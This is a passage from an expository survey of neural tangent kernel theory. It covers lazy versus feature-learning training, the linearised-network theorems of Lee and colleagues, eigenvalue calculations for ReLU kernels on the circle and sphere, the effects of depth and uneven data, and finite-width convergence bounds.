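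Even when low frequencies decay faster, a low-frequency component that starts out very large can make up most of the error after a small high-frequency component has become negligible.

If all the eigenvalues are positive, unlimited training fits every example, and the kernel then determines the output at other inputs. If k lists the values Θ(x, xᵢ) between a new input x and the training inputs, the final output is

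f(x) = k·Θ⁻¹·y + (f₀(x) − k·Θ⁻¹·f₀),

where f₀(x) is the initial output at x and f₀ without an argument lists the initial outputs at the training inputs. The first term is kernel regression without a ridge penalty. The bracket is what remains of the random initial function. It is zero at the training inputs and averages to zero over random starts. Chizat and colleagues remove it by giving every hidden unit a twin with the same input weights and the opposite output weight, so that the network starts at exactly zero.

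### Training every layer instead of the last

The four inputs at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° show how the order changes when the hidden weights also train. On these inputs, the hidden layer's part of the kernel is 1 between an input and itself and 0 between two different inputs, so it adds 1/4 to every eigenvalue of the NNGP kernel.

| Component | Eigenvalue, output layer only | Time to 5% | Eigenvalue, both layers | Time to 5% |
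|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.41 | 7.3 | 0.66 | 4.5 |
| Frequency 1 | 0.25 | 12 | 0.50 | 6.0 |
| Alternating | 0.09 | 33 | 0.34 | 8.8 |

Training both layers speeds up the learning of every component, and of the alternating pattern most. The alternating pattern takes 1.9 times as long to learn as the constant, down from 4.5 times when only the output layer trains. The components are still learned in the same order, but the bias towards simple ones is weaker. This is in line with Yang and Salman's finding that complex components usually have a larger share in the tangent kernel.

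The trained functions differ too. Suppose the network has learned the value 1 at a single input. With only the output layer trained, the average prediction at 90° from that input is 0.32, as in the earlier Bayesian example. With both layers trained, it is 0.32/2 = 0.16.

*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) describes the whole distribution of trained networks, not just its average. If only the output layer trains, gradient descent from random starts draws functions from the exact Bayesian posterior of the NNGP. If every layer trains, the outputs are still jointly normal at every moment, but in general they no longer match the posterior of any probabilistic model. In the single-measurement example, the variance of the prediction at 90° is 0.90 when only the output layer trains and 0.92 when both layers train. The gap is small here, but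 it shows that training every layer of a wide network differs from Bayesian inference with its random initial functions, even in the limit.

### The linearised network

A tangent kernel that never changes means that the output is a linear function of the parameters. The network then equals its first-order approximation around the starting point,

f_lin(x) = f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x)·(θ − θ₀),

where ∇f₀(x) is the vector of parameter gradients at initialisation. This is linear in θ but usually not in x, so the function can still be a complicated one. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) compares it to linear response in physics, where a system reacts in proportion to a small disturbance.

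The main theorem of Lee and colleagues bounds the error of this approximation. It assumes that all hidden layers have the same width m, that the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel matrix is positive, and that the step size is below 2/(λ_min + λ_max). With high probability, the gap between f and f_lin and the change in the kernel both stay below a constant divided by √m throughout training. The earlier result of Jacot and colleagues was limited to a fixed training period, infinitely small steps and layers that widen one at a time. The newer theorem removes these three restrictions, but it also requires a smooth activation function.

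The proof has to avoid a circular argument, because the kernel stays fixed only if the weights move little, and the weights move little only if the residual shrinks quickly, which depends on the kernel. Lee and colleagues start with a small ball around the initial weights. While the weights are inside it, the kernel's smallest eigenvalue stays above a third of its limiting value, so the residual decays at least exponentially. The total distance the weights move is therefore finite, and in a wide enough network it is too short for them to leave the ball.

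*Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) gives a complete, computer-checked proof of this type, written in the proof language Lean, for tanh networks with one hidden layer, fixed biases and a special paired initialisation. Under the theorem, the squared size of the residual stays below ‖y‖² · exp(−λ₀t/2), where λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue. The theorem requires networks far wider than those used in practice. Such a bound shows that training succeeds but does not show the order of learning, because it applies the slowest component's rate to every component.

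Theorems about the limit do not give the width at which the approximation becomes accurate, so Lee and colleagues compared real networks with their linearised versions. They trained a ReLU network with five hidden layers of 2,048 units each to tell horses from planes in 256 CIFAR-10 images. Its outputs, individual weights, and training and test losses closely followed curves that they computed from the initial kernel without training the linear model. The network's own empirical kernel gave better predictions than the infinite-width kernel. This is consistent with the size of the errors, since the kernel's random variation at initialisation is of order 1/√m, whereas its drift during training was closer to 1/m in their measurements.

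They also trained 100 tanh networks with three hidden layers of 8,192 units on 128 examples. The mean and spread of the outputs followed the predicted distribution throughout training and ended up noticeably different from the NNGP posterior. The largest test used a wide residual network with 1,024 channels per layer and all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and the original and linearised models again behaved alike. Lee and colleagues concluded that "a surprising number of realistic neural networks" may be in this regime. But their experiments used small step sizes, and most used few examples. In tests with 32 to 4,096 examples, the gap between the network and its approximation grew with dataset size and shrank with width.

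With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the agreement can break down late in training. This loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident, so some outputs keep growing instead of settling at a target value. In *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, Yu, Tian and Chen (2025) prove that at any finite width, the empirical kernel eventually moves away from its limit. This is consistent with the experiments of Lee and colleagues, where the deviation began later in wider networks. In *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026) show that the kernel can be kept nearly constant by penalising the movement of the parameters or by using non-degenerate targets, such as class probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Even then, the separate exponential decays are specific to the squared loss, because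 cross-entropy makes the equation for the outputs nonlinear.

### Is it the width or the scale?

Chizat and colleagues argue that a constant kernel is not specific to neural networks, and that it results from the scale of the output rather than the number of parameters. They call this regime lazy training. A model with one parameter illustrates the argument. Suppose f = c · (θ² − 1), and training starts at θ = 1, where the output is zero, with a target output of 1. The derivative is 2cθ, so the tangent kernel is 4c²θ². At the end of training θ² = 1 + 1/c, so the kernel has grown by a fraction 1/c, which is 100% for c = 1 and 1% for c = 100. When c is large, a tiny change in θ produces the required output, and any smooth function is nearly linear over such a short distance.

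For a general model and the squared loss, their criterion for lazy training is that

κ = (initial error) · (size of the second derivatives) / (size of the first derivatives)²

is much smaller than 1. In the example κ = 1/(2c). Multiplying the initial weights of a ReLU network without biases by a large number has the same effect as increasing c, as long as the initial output stays bounded.

This explains the role of the factor 1/√m. If a network with one hidden layer multiplies the sum over its units by s, then κ is at most of order 1/√m + 1/(m·s). With s = 1/√m, both terms vanish as the width grows, so training becomes lazy. With s = 1/m, the second term is 1 at any width. This gives a different infinite-width limit, in which the weights move substantially and the kernel changes with them.

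*On the linearity of large non-linear models* (2020) rejects scaling as the explanation for a constant kernel. It shows that a kernel is constant if and only if the model is linear in its parameters, and that certain wide networks with a linear output layer become linear within any fixed distance of their starting point as width grows. The disagreement seems smaller than the wording suggests, because width brings the network close to linear within a fixed distance, while the scale s determines whether training stays within that distance. In the one-hidden-layer network, the second derivatives are of order s, so they shrink as the width m grows, whether s = 1/√m or s = 1/m. But the gradient has length of order s·√m, so changing the output by 1 takes a movement of order 1 if s = 1/√m and of order √m if s = 1/m. In the second case, training leaves the region where the linear approximation is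 good.

The practical question is whether useful networks are lazy. Chizat and colleagues first trained ReLU networks to imitate a network with three hidden units on inputs with 100 coordinates. With the factor 1/√m the test error was poor and got worse as the width increased, while with 1/m it stayed close to zero. They then multiplied the output of VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, by factors from 1 to 10 million. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell significantly and then levelled off, as one would expect if the network had become linear. Widened networks showed the same gap:

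| Network | Test accuracy, standard | Test accuracy, linearised | Training accuracy, linearised |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, 8 times wider | 89.7% | 61.7% | 61.0% |
| ResNet-18, 7 times wider | 91.0% | 56.7% | 55.0% |

Part of this gap comes from unfinished training. The linearised networks have more than enough parameters to fit every training image, yet they got about 40% of them wrong. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, meaning that the eigenvalues are so unequal that some components would take far too long to learn. The table shows that these models are impractical, but it does not show how accurate they would be after unlimited training. Other methods with fixed features reached 82% to 84% on the same task, so a fixed kernel does not by itself explain scores near 60%.

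These results are compatible with the close agreement that Lee and colleagues found. Chizat and colleagues accept that sufficiently wide networks with the usual random initialisation become lazy, but they claim that the networks that perform well are far from that limit.

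## Which functions have large eigenvalues: calculations on the circle and the sphere

Whether a very wide network learns low frequencies first depends on which functions have large eigenvalues. Exact formulas for the eigenvalues exist when the inputs are spread evenly around a circle or over a sphere. These formulas confirm that ReLU networks are biased towards low frequencies, with an exception for odd frequencies in shallow networks without biases.

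### Why waves are the eigenfunctions on a circle

The weights of a random network come from a normal distribution, which has no preferred direction. Rotating both inputs by the same angle therefore leaves the infinite-width kernel unchanged. For inputs at angles γ and γ′ on the unit circle, the kernel depends only on the difference θ = γ − γ′, so we can write it as K(θ). Multiplying it by a wave and averaging over evenly spread inputs gives

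(1/2π) ∫ K(γ − γ′) · cos kγ′ dγ′ = (1/2π) ∫ K(θ) · cos(kγ − kθ) dθ,

where both integrals run once round the circle. This operation, which slides one function along another and averages the product, is a convolution. Since cos(kγ − kθ) = cos kγ · cos kθ + sin kγ · sin kθ, the right side splits into two parts. The kernel has the same value at θ and −θ, so the sine part averages to zero. What remains is cos kγ multiplied by

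λₖ = (1/2π) ∫ K(θ) · cos kθ dθ.

So cos kγ is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λₖ, and the same steps give the same eigenvalue for sin kγ. The argument does not depend on the activation function or the depth, which affect only the sizes of the eigenvalues.

### The eigenvalues on the circle

Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, worked out the eigenvalues for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Its hidden weights and biases train, and its output weights stay at random values of +1 or −1. The biases start at zero. The kernel is

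K(θ) = (cos θ + 1) · (π − |θ|) / (4π), for θ between −π and π.

This is a quarter of the hidden layer's contribution to the tangent kernel, in the normalisation used earlier and with biases included. The factor of a quarter slows all components equally, so it does not change the order in which they are learned.

The integral is easy because π − |θ| contains very few waves. Its average against cos jθ is π/2 for j = 0, 2/(πj²) for odd j and zero for every other even j. Multiplying by cos θ moves each wave up and down by one frequency, since cos θ · cos jθ = ½cos(j + 1)θ + ½cos(j − 1)θ. Adding the shifted and unshifted waves gives

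- λ₀ = 1/8 + 1/(2π²)
- λ₁ = 1/16 + 1/(2π²)
- λₖ = (k² + 1) / (2π²(k² − 1)²) for even k from 2 upwards
- λₖ = 1/(2π²k²) for odd k from 3 upwards.

The error in each wave decays as exp(−λₖt), so it falls to 5% of its starting size at t = ln 20/λₖ, or about 3/λₖ.

| Frequency k | Eigenvalue | Time to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.176 | 17 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 26 |
| 2 | 0.0281 | 106 |
| 3 | 0.0056 | 532 |
| 4 | 0.0038 | 783 |
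| 14 | 0.00026 | 11,400 |

The eigenvalues fall with each increase in frequency, so this network does learn low frequencies first. If the target is a sum of waves with k = 4 and k = 14, the k = 14 wave still has 81% of its initial error when the error in the k = 4 wave has fallen to 5%. Learning time grows unevenly at first. Frequency 3 takes five times as long as frequency 2, but frequency 4 takes only 1.5 times as long as frequency 3. At high frequencies both formulas approach 1/(2π²k²), so doubling the frequency quadruples the learning time. Basri and colleagues measured learning times in real networks that grew at close to this rate.

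Basri and colleagues list the coefficients of the series K(θ) = c₀ + c₁cos θ + c₂cos 2θ + …, and for k ≥ 1 these are twice the eigenvalues, because the sine and cosine waves of frequency k both contribute to the cos kθ term. A reader who used these coefficients as decay rates would wrongly conclude that the network learns frequency 1 (0.226) before the constant (0.176).

### Bias terms and the missing odd frequencies

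Without biases, the factor cos θ + 1 becomes cos θ, so only the shifted waves remain. The constant in π − |θ| moves to frequency 1, and the odd waves move to even frequencies. Every odd frequency from 3 up therefore has eigenvalue zero, so a wide network of this kind never learns cos 3γ, although it learns cos 4γ and cos 14γ.

This limitation comes from the ReLU function itself. ReLU equals (u + |u|)/2, so each hidden unit computes half of w·x plus half of |w·x|. On the circle, w·x is a wave of frequency 1, and |w·x| contains only even frequencies because it has the same value at opposite inputs. The network's output therefore has no odd frequencies above 1 for any choice of weights. This holds at any width and after any amount of training, even far outside the kernel regime.

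This failure can go unnoticed on a finite training set. At 51 evenly spaced points, cos 3γ and cos 48γ have the same values, so a network without biases can match samples of cos 3γ by using the even frequency 48. In a test by Basri and colleagues, a network with 2,000 hidden units passed through all 51 points but varied wildly between them. Gradient descent is unlikely to fit even the training points, because for an odd number n of evenly spaced points, the kernel matrix's eigenvalue for cos 3γ is only about 1/(8n²). When n = 1,001, this is less than 1/200,000 of the eigenvalue for frequency 2. This is consistent with Basri and colleagues' experiments, where training hardly reduced the error on odd frequencies.

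Trainable biases solve the problem even if they start at zero. The gradient with respect to a hidden bias is proportional to σ′(w·x), a step function on the circle, which is the sum of a constant and waves of odd frequency.

### From the circle to the sphere

On a sphere, the kernel again depends only on the angle between two inputs, or equivalently their inner product t = x·x′. The eigenfunctions are now spherical harmonics instead of waves. The reason is easiest to see for the harmonics of degree 1, which are the coordinates of x. By symmetry, the average of K(x·x′) · x′ over all x′ must lie along x, so it equals λ₁x. Each coordinate is therefore an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ₁.

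The Funk–Hecke theorem, a classical result about functions on spheres, extends this to every degree. Any spherical harmonic of degree k is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue

λₖ = C · ∫ K(t) · Pₖ(t) · (1 − t²)^((d−3)/2) dt, with t running from −1 to 1.

Pₖ is the Legendre polynomial of degree k in d dimensions, scaled so that Pₖ(1) = 1. The power of 1 − t² is proportional to the share of the sphere with inner product t with x, and the constant C makes these shares add up to 1. When d = 2 and t = cos θ, Pₖ(t) = cos kθ, and the formula reduces to the one for the circle.

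Applying it to the same kernel on the ordinary sphere (d = 3) gives a steeper list:

| Degree k | Eigenvalue on the sphere | Time to 5% on the sphere | Time to 5% on the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.156 | 19 | 17 |
| 1 | 0.0729 | 41 | 26 |
| 2 | 0.0137 | 219 | 106 |
| 3 | 0.0020 | 1,534 | 532 |
| 4 | 0.0011 | 2,629 | 783 |
| 14 | 0.000027 | 112,000 | 11,400 |

The extra dimension barely affects the constant, but it makes degree 14 about ten times slower.

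### How a corner in the kernel sets the rate

At high frequencies k, the eigenvalues fall as 1/k² on the circle and 1/k³ on the sphere. Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, prove the general rate for a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases. In d input dimensions, the nonzero eigenvalues of the tangent kernel fall as k^(−d), or as k^(−d−2) if only the output layer trains. On the circle, doubling a high frequency therefore multiplies the learning time by 4 when both layers train and by 16 when only the output layer does.

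Some papers write S^d for the sphere in d + 1 dimensions, and their exponents then look larger by one for the same result.

Both rates come from the shape of the kernel where the two inputs coincide. Near θ = 0, the circle kernel above is approximately ½ − |θ|/(2π), so it has a corner at θ = 0 where the slope drops by 1/π. Integrating the formula for λₖ by parts twice shows that a drop of size J in the slope contributes J/(2πk²) to the eigenvalue. With J = 1/π, this is 1/(2π²k²), the value that both exact formulas approach.

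The corner appears because ReLU units switch on and off abruptly. Turning an input by a small angle θ switches a fraction |θ|/π of the hidden units. The gradient for a hidden weight contains σ′, which jumps between 0 and 1 when the unit switches, so the kernel drops in proportion to |θ|. The gradient for an output weight is the unit's output, which is close to zero when the unit switches. The output layer's kernel is therefore smoother, and its expansion begins 1 − θ²/2 + |θ|³/(3π). Its first jump is in the third derivative, so its eigenvalues on the circle fall as k^(−4).

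Bietti and Bach (2020), in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, prove this for any dimension. If the kernel near t = 1 is a polynomial in 1 − t plus a multiple of (1 − t)^ν, where ν is not an integer, then the eigenvalues fall as k^(−d−2ν+1). Since 1 − t is about θ²/2, a term in |θ| has ν = ½ and gives k^(−d), while a term in |θ|³ has ν = 3/2 and gives k^(−d−2).

A corner at t = −1, where the inputs are opposite, also affects the eigenvalues. In a network with one hidden layer and no biases, it has the same size as the corner at t = 1. The two corners reinforce each other for even degrees and cancel for odd ones, which also explains why the odd frequencies are missing. With biases, the factor cos θ + 1 is zero at opposite inputs, which removes the corner there.

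The slower decay lets a network learn fine detail sooner, but it also makes the learned function less stable. The squared distance between the parameter gradients at two inputs is 2K(0) − 2K(θ). At a corner this is proportional to |θ|, so the distance grows as the square root of the angle. For inputs 0.01 radians apart, the distance is about 0.08 when both layers train and 0.01 when only the output layer does, so a small change in the input can change the output more when both layers train. Bietti and Mairal describe this as a trade-off between smoothness and approximation.

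The same eigenvalues also affect what the network predicts between its training examples. Write aᵢ for the coefficient of a function along the eigenfunction with eigenvalue λᵢ. A kernel model that starts from zero and trains indefinitely converges to the function with the smallest sum of aᵢ²/λᵢ among all those that fit the data. High-frequency components have small eigenvalues, so they add more to this sum than low-frequency components of the same size, and they are also learned more slowly. Bietti and Mairal show that the sum is finite for an even function with bounded derivatives up to order d/2. If only the output layer is trained, the function must have one more bounded derivative for the same guarantee to hold.

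### Smooth activation functions

If the activation function is infinitely differentiable, the kernel has no corner, and the theorem of Bietti and Bach implies that the eigenvalues fall faster than any power of k. For example, a network with exponential units, σ(u) = exp(u − 1), has the tangent kernel (1 + cos θ) · exp(cos θ − 1) on the circle. From k = 4 to k = 14, this kernel's eigenvalue falls by a factor of about a trillion, whereas the ReLU eigenvalue in the first table falls by a factor of 15.

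The contrast is much weaker at low frequencies. From k = 0 to k = 4, the exponential network's eigenvalue falls by a factor of 131 and the ReLU network's by a factor of 46. A smooth activation function with a sharp bend should behave much like ReLU until the waves become fine enough to resolve the bend. How sharply an activation function bends may therefore matter more in practice than whether it is mathematically smooth.

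### Inputs with many dimensions

The rate k^(−d) describes frequencies k much higher than the dimension d, so it is of little use for most data. An MNIST image, for example, has 784 pixels, and 2^(−784) is about 10^(−236). If the rate held at k = 2, even quadratic functions would be practically impossible to learn. Cao and colleagues therefore study the case where d is much larger than k. For even k, they state a lower bound on the eigenvalue of order d^(1−k).

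The exponent in this bound appears to be off by one. The eigenvalues, counted once per harmonic, must add up to the kernel's value at identical inputs, which is 3/2 in the paper's normalisation. About dᵏ/k! harmonics have degree k, so their common eigenvalue cannot exceed roughly 1.5 · k!/dᵏ. An order of d^(−k) also agrees with the theorem by Ghosh and colleagues described earlier, in which learning the degree-k components takes training time of about dᵏ. The qualitative conclusion of Cao and colleagues still holds, since low degrees are still learned first and the eigenvalues are far larger than k^(−d).

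The kernel's power series in t gives the size as well as the order. As d grows, the eigenvalue of degree k multiplied by the number of harmonics of that degree approaches the coefficient of tᵏ. For the full tangent kernel of a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, the series begins

0.32 + t + 0.48t² + 0.07t⁴,

and all the coefficients add up to 2. The constant therefore has 16% of the total, the linear functions 50% and the quadratic ones 24%. But in 784 dimensions, 784 linear functions divide the 50% among themselves, and about 308,000 quadratic functions divide the 24%. The times to 5% are about 9 for the constant, 2,300 for a linear function and 1.9 million for a quadratic one.

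So in high dimensions a single high-degree component is slow to learn mainly because there are so many others of the same degree. These numbers assume that inputs are spread evenly over the whole sphere, and real images are not.

Eigenvalues appear to decay more slowly when they are ranked individually than when they are grouped by degree. On a sphere in d dimensions, where the eigenvalues decay with degree k as k^(−d), the i-th largest eigenvalue decays roughly as i^(−d/(d−1)). This is 1/i² on the circle (d = 2) and close to 1/i when d is large.

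### Why depth does not change the ReLU rate

Bietti and Bach prove that, in the kernel regime, depth does not change the rate at which a fully connected ReLU network learns high frequencies, even though it allows the network to represent more complicated functions. At every depth, the eigenvalues are of order k^(−d) for the tangent kernel and k^(−d−2) when only the output layer is trained.

The recursion for the tangent kernel shows why. For two inputs separated by a small angle, the angle between their representations in the next layer is almost the same, so the corner passes through each layer without changing its type. With the normalisation used earlier, the kernel near θ = 0 is approximately

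- 2 − |θ|/π with one hidden layer
- 3 − 3|θ|/π with two
- 4 − 6|θ|/π with three.

Each added layer makes the corner sharper, which increases the high-frequency eigenvalues by a constant factor but does not change the exponent of their decay. Depth also restores the missing odd frequencies, even without biases. With two hidden layers, the corner at opposite inputs is only a sixth as sharp as the main one, so the two no longer cancel.

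This result depends on ReLU. With step units, which output 0 or 1, each layer maps a small angle to one proportional to its square root. The kernel's corner therefore sharpens with every layer, and eigenvalue decay slows from k^(−d) towards k^(−d+1). However, gradient descent cannot train these hidden layers, because the derivative of a step is zero almost everywhere.

Bietti and Bach also compared depths on real images, using kernel regression with 50,000 training examples. As the number of hidden layers in the tangent kernel rose from one to four, test accuracy stayed between 98.46% and 98.53% on MNIST and between 90.50% and 90.65% on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. They concluded that the kernel regime cannot explain the benefits of depth in fully connected networks. That seems right for these kernels, but it is weak evidence about other architectures. *On the Spectral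 Bias of Convolutional Neural Tangent and Gaussian Process Kernels* (Geifman, Galun and colleagues, 2022) proves that the eigenfunctions for convolutional ReLU networks are products of spherical harmonics, each defined on the channels of one pixel. The eigenvalues still fall polynomially, at rates that depend on how the network combines features across its layers.

Even fully connected networks whose eigenvalues decay at the same rate at high frequencies can differ at low ones. In *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020) computed the eigenvalues for networks of many depths on the circle and the ordinary sphere. The eigenvalues of deeper networks fell more slowly at low frequencies and matched the decay rate of shallower networks only at higher ones. The paper reports that deep networks learn frequencies 6 to 10 almost as fast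 as frequencies 1 to 5, but that shallow networks do not.

The four evenly spaced inputs used earlier show a similar effect. With one hidden layer, the eigenvalue for frequency 1 is 1.47 times that of the alternating pattern, and with three hidden layers it is 1.29 times. The ratio of the constant function's eigenvalue to that of frequency 1 rises from 1.3 to 2.1. So depth strengthens the bias toward a constant function and weakens the bias toward lower frequencies among functions that vary.

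### The match with the Laplace kernel

Statisticians used kernels with the same kind of corner long before neural tangent kernels were introduced. One is the Laplace kernel, exp(−c‖x − x′‖), which falls linearly at small distances. In *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels*, Geifman, Yadav and colleagues (2020) prove that on a sphere it has the same eigenfunctions as the tangent kernel of a ReLU network with biases, and that both kernels' eigenvalues fall as k^(−d) when the network has one hidden layer. For deeper networks, they show only that the tangent kernel's eigenvalues decay no faster than this.

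Chen and Xu (2020), in *Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS*, closed this gap at the same time as Bietti and Bach but by a different method. They expanded both kernels in powers of t and compared the coefficients of tⁿ, which fall as n^(−3/2) for the Laplace kernel and at least that fast for the tangent kernel. Together with the earlier lower bound, this proves that at every depth the two kernels have the same reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which is the set of functions for which the sum of aᵢ²/λᵢ is finite.

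The Gaussian kernel, exp(−c‖x − x′‖²), is smooth, and the time it needs to learn frequency k grows exponentially with k. Geifman and colleagues use this to explain an earlier experiment in which networks and the Laplace kernel needed similar numbers of steps to fit random labels, while the Gaussian kernel took much longer. The individual eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel and the Laplace kernel differ even after rescaling. Still, their similarity suggests that spectral bias in the kernel regime depends little on anything specific to neural networks, since the Laplace kernel, a one-line formula from standard statistics, gives nearly the same order of learning.

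The match between the two kernels applies to inputs of equal length. Doubling the input of a ReLU network without biases doubles its output, so the network can learn only a linear function along any ray from the origin. The Laplace kernel has no such restriction. Geifman and colleagues found that the differences between the kernels away from the sphere had little effect in experiments with properly normalised data.

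### When the data are uneven

The rule that each component decays as exp(−λt) holds for any distribution of inputs, as Bowman and Montúfar, in *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks*, set out for the ideal case of infinite width and unlimited data. However, the components are no longer waves when the data are uneven. On a circle with data density p, the eigenfunctions satisfy

∫ K(γ − γ′) · p(γ′) · f(γ′) dγ′ = λ · f(γ).

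The corner in the kernel again controls the high frequencies. Differentiating this equation twice turns the corner into a spike at γ′ = γ, which leaves

λ · f″(γ) = −p(γ) · f(γ)/π + smoother terms.

Where the density is constant and the frequency is high, the solution is approximately a wave whose frequency k satisfies λ = p/(πk²). The eigenvalue λ is the same everywhere for a given eigenfunction, so the eigenfunction oscillates faster where the data are denser, with a local frequency proportional to √p. Basri and colleagues derive eigenfunctions of this form for densities that are constant on each of several arcs. In their main example, three equal arcs have densities in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, and the frequencies of each eigenfunction on these arcs are in the ratio 1 : 1.41 : 2.

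The time to learn a wave of frequency k in a region of density p is therefore proportional to k²/p. In the sparsest arc of the example, the error at frequency 5 falls to 5% at about t = 3,450. Frequency 10 in the densest arc takes about the same time, and frequency 8 there takes only about 2,200. The network therefore learns lower frequencies first within each region, but it can learn a higher frequency in a dense region before a lower one in a sparse region.

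This makes early stopping difficult. Suppose that the true function varies slowly and the labels contain rapidly varying noise. By the time the network has learned the true function where examples are scarce, it may already have fitted much of the noise where they are plentiful, so no single stopping time suits both regions.

Basri and colleagues prove that learning a pure wave of frequency k over the whole circle takes at most on the order of k²/p* steps, up to logarithmic factors, where p* is the lowest density on the circle. The proof covers a network with one hidden layer and fixed output weights, and a density that is constant on each arc.

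In higher dimensions, they conjecture that learning a harmonic of degree k near an input x takes time of order k^d/p(x). The evidence for this is weaker and comes from simulations. On the ordinary sphere, they gave one hemisphere two, three or four times the density of the other, and the median learning times differed by factors of 1.76, 2.45 and 2.99, less than the predicted 2, 3 and 4. They attribute the shortfall to how sensitive these experiments are to the sampling of the inputs.

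Moderately uneven data can leave the usual order intact for the target as a whole. Cao and colleagues tried three uneven distributions in ten dimensions, including one with three quarters of the inputs in one half of the sphere. Spherical harmonics are not the exact eigenfunctions for these inputs, but the networks still learned the lower-degree components faster.

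## What has been proved for networks of finite width

The eigenvalues in the previous section belong to the kernels of infinitely wide networks. At finite width the kernel is random and changes during training, so each component of the residual follows its exponential curve only approximately. Several theorems bound the error and prove a spectral bias for finite networks, but they require widths far larger than any in use.

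### Separate rates on the training inputs

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, study a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases. Only the hidden weights train, and they start as normal random numbers with standard deviation κ. The output weights stay at random values of +1 or −1. All inputs have length 1 and all labels lie between −1 and 1. The limiting kernel gives the n × n matrix

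Hᵢⱼ = xᵢ·xⱼ · (π − θᵢⱼ)/(2π),

where θᵢⱼ is the angle between two inputs. Let vᵢ and λᵢ be its eigenvectors and eigenvalues, and λ₀ the smallest eigenvalue, which is positive if no two inputs are parallel. The loss here is a sum over examples instead of an average, so these eigenvalues are n times as large as in the earlier convention. With probability at least 1 − δ, the size of the residual after any number of steps t is

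‖f − y‖ = √( Σᵢ (1 − ηλᵢ)²ᵗ · (vᵢ·y)² ) ± ε.

The theorem requires a step size η of at most order λ₀/n², an initial scale κ of at most order εδ/√n, and a width m of at least order n⁷/(λ₀⁴κ²δ⁴ε²).

The proof shows where these powers come from. Leaving out δ and logarithms, it has four steps:

1. At the start, each kernel entry is an average over m independent units, so the random kernel matrix differs from H by about n/√m.
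2. By an earlier theorem of Du and colleagues, the residual shrinks at least geometrically. Each unit's weight vector therefore moves a total distance of at most order n/(λ₀√m).
3. A ReLU unit changes its part of the kernel only if it switches on or off at some input. A movement of length R can switch only the units whose weighted sum started within R of zero, which is a fraction of about R/κ. Over all n² entries, the kernel matrix changes by at most order n³/(λ₀κ√m).
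4. Each training step therefore multiplies the residual by I − ηH and adds a small error. These errors add up to at most order n^(7/2)/(λ₀²κ√m).

Setting the last quantity equal to ε and solving for m gives the width.

For n = 1,000, the factor n⁷ alone is 10²¹. For a fixed ε, the condition on κ adds another factor of n. The smallest eigenvalue, λ₀, can increase the bound much further. If 1,001 inputs are evenly spaced around a circle, λ₀ is at most about 1/4,000, and 1/λ₀⁴ exceeds 10¹⁴.

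These widths are sufficient but probably not necessary. Arora and colleagues trained networks with 10,000 hidden units on 10,000 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10, for which n⁷ is 10²⁸. The training speeds still followed the predicted order. The true labels lay mostly along the leading eigenvectors, and the network fitted them fastest. Random labels had nearly equal components along all eigenvectors and took longer. Labels placed along the last eigenvector took longest.

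The theorem concerns the total residual, but its proof also covers each component separately. The proof shows that f − y equals −(I − ηH)ᵗ·y plus a small vector, so every component stays close to its own curve. For this network, the components with small eigenvalues are therefore provably learned more slowly on the training inputs. But the eigenvectors depend on the particular training sample, and the theorem does not connect them to frequencies.

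The same control over the weights also limits the error on new inputs. For a loss bounded between 0 and 1 that changes no faster than the prediction, Arora and colleagues bound this error by √(2·y·H⁻¹y/n) plus a term that vanishes as n grows. Here y·H⁻¹y equals Σᵢ (vᵢ·y)²/λᵢ, a version of the sum that measures the complexity of a function in a kernel model. For targets of the form (β·x)ᵖ, where p is 1 or an even number, this sum stays below 9p²·‖β‖²ᵖ however many examples there are. The result excludes odd powers above 1 because a network without biases cannot learn the odd frequencies above 1.

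### When the smallest eigenvalue vanishes

A guarantee based on λ₀ gets weaker as the dataset grows. Su and Yang (2019), in *On Learning Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, prove that when the loss is averaged over examples, the smallest eigenvalue tends to zero as n increases, whatever the input distribution. The guaranteed convergence rate then also tends to zero, even if the target is a simple linear function.

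Their remedy is to use only the leading eigenfunctions. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue in the leading group, g the gap between it and the next one, and E the largest error from leaving out the rest of the target. For a similar ReLU network, and up to a chosen stopping time, the root-mean-square residual on the training inputs is at most

(1 − ¾ηλ)ᵗ + C/(g√n) + 2√2·E,

where C depends only on the allowed probability of failure. None of the eigenvalues in this bound depends on n. If the target lies entirely within the leading group, then E = 0 and a width of order n·log n/λ⁴ is enough.

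The dependence on n is much better, but the constant is still huge. On the circle, the kernel in this theorem gives the frequency-4 wave an eigenvalue of 0.0077, so 1/λ⁴ is about 290 million.

### Arbitrary targets

Cao and colleagues removed the condition on the target. They train both layers of a ReLU network and follow only the part of the residual that lies along the leading eigenfunctions φ₁, …, φᵣ. On the training inputs, the coefficients of the residual and of the labels are

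cᵢ(t) = (1/n) · Σⱼ φᵢ(xⱼ) · (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ) and bᵢ = (1/n) · Σⱼ φᵢ(xⱼ) · yⱼ.

With λ and g as before, their Theorem 4.2 gives, with high probability,

‖c(t)‖ ≤ 2(1 − λ)ᵗ · ‖b‖ + ε.

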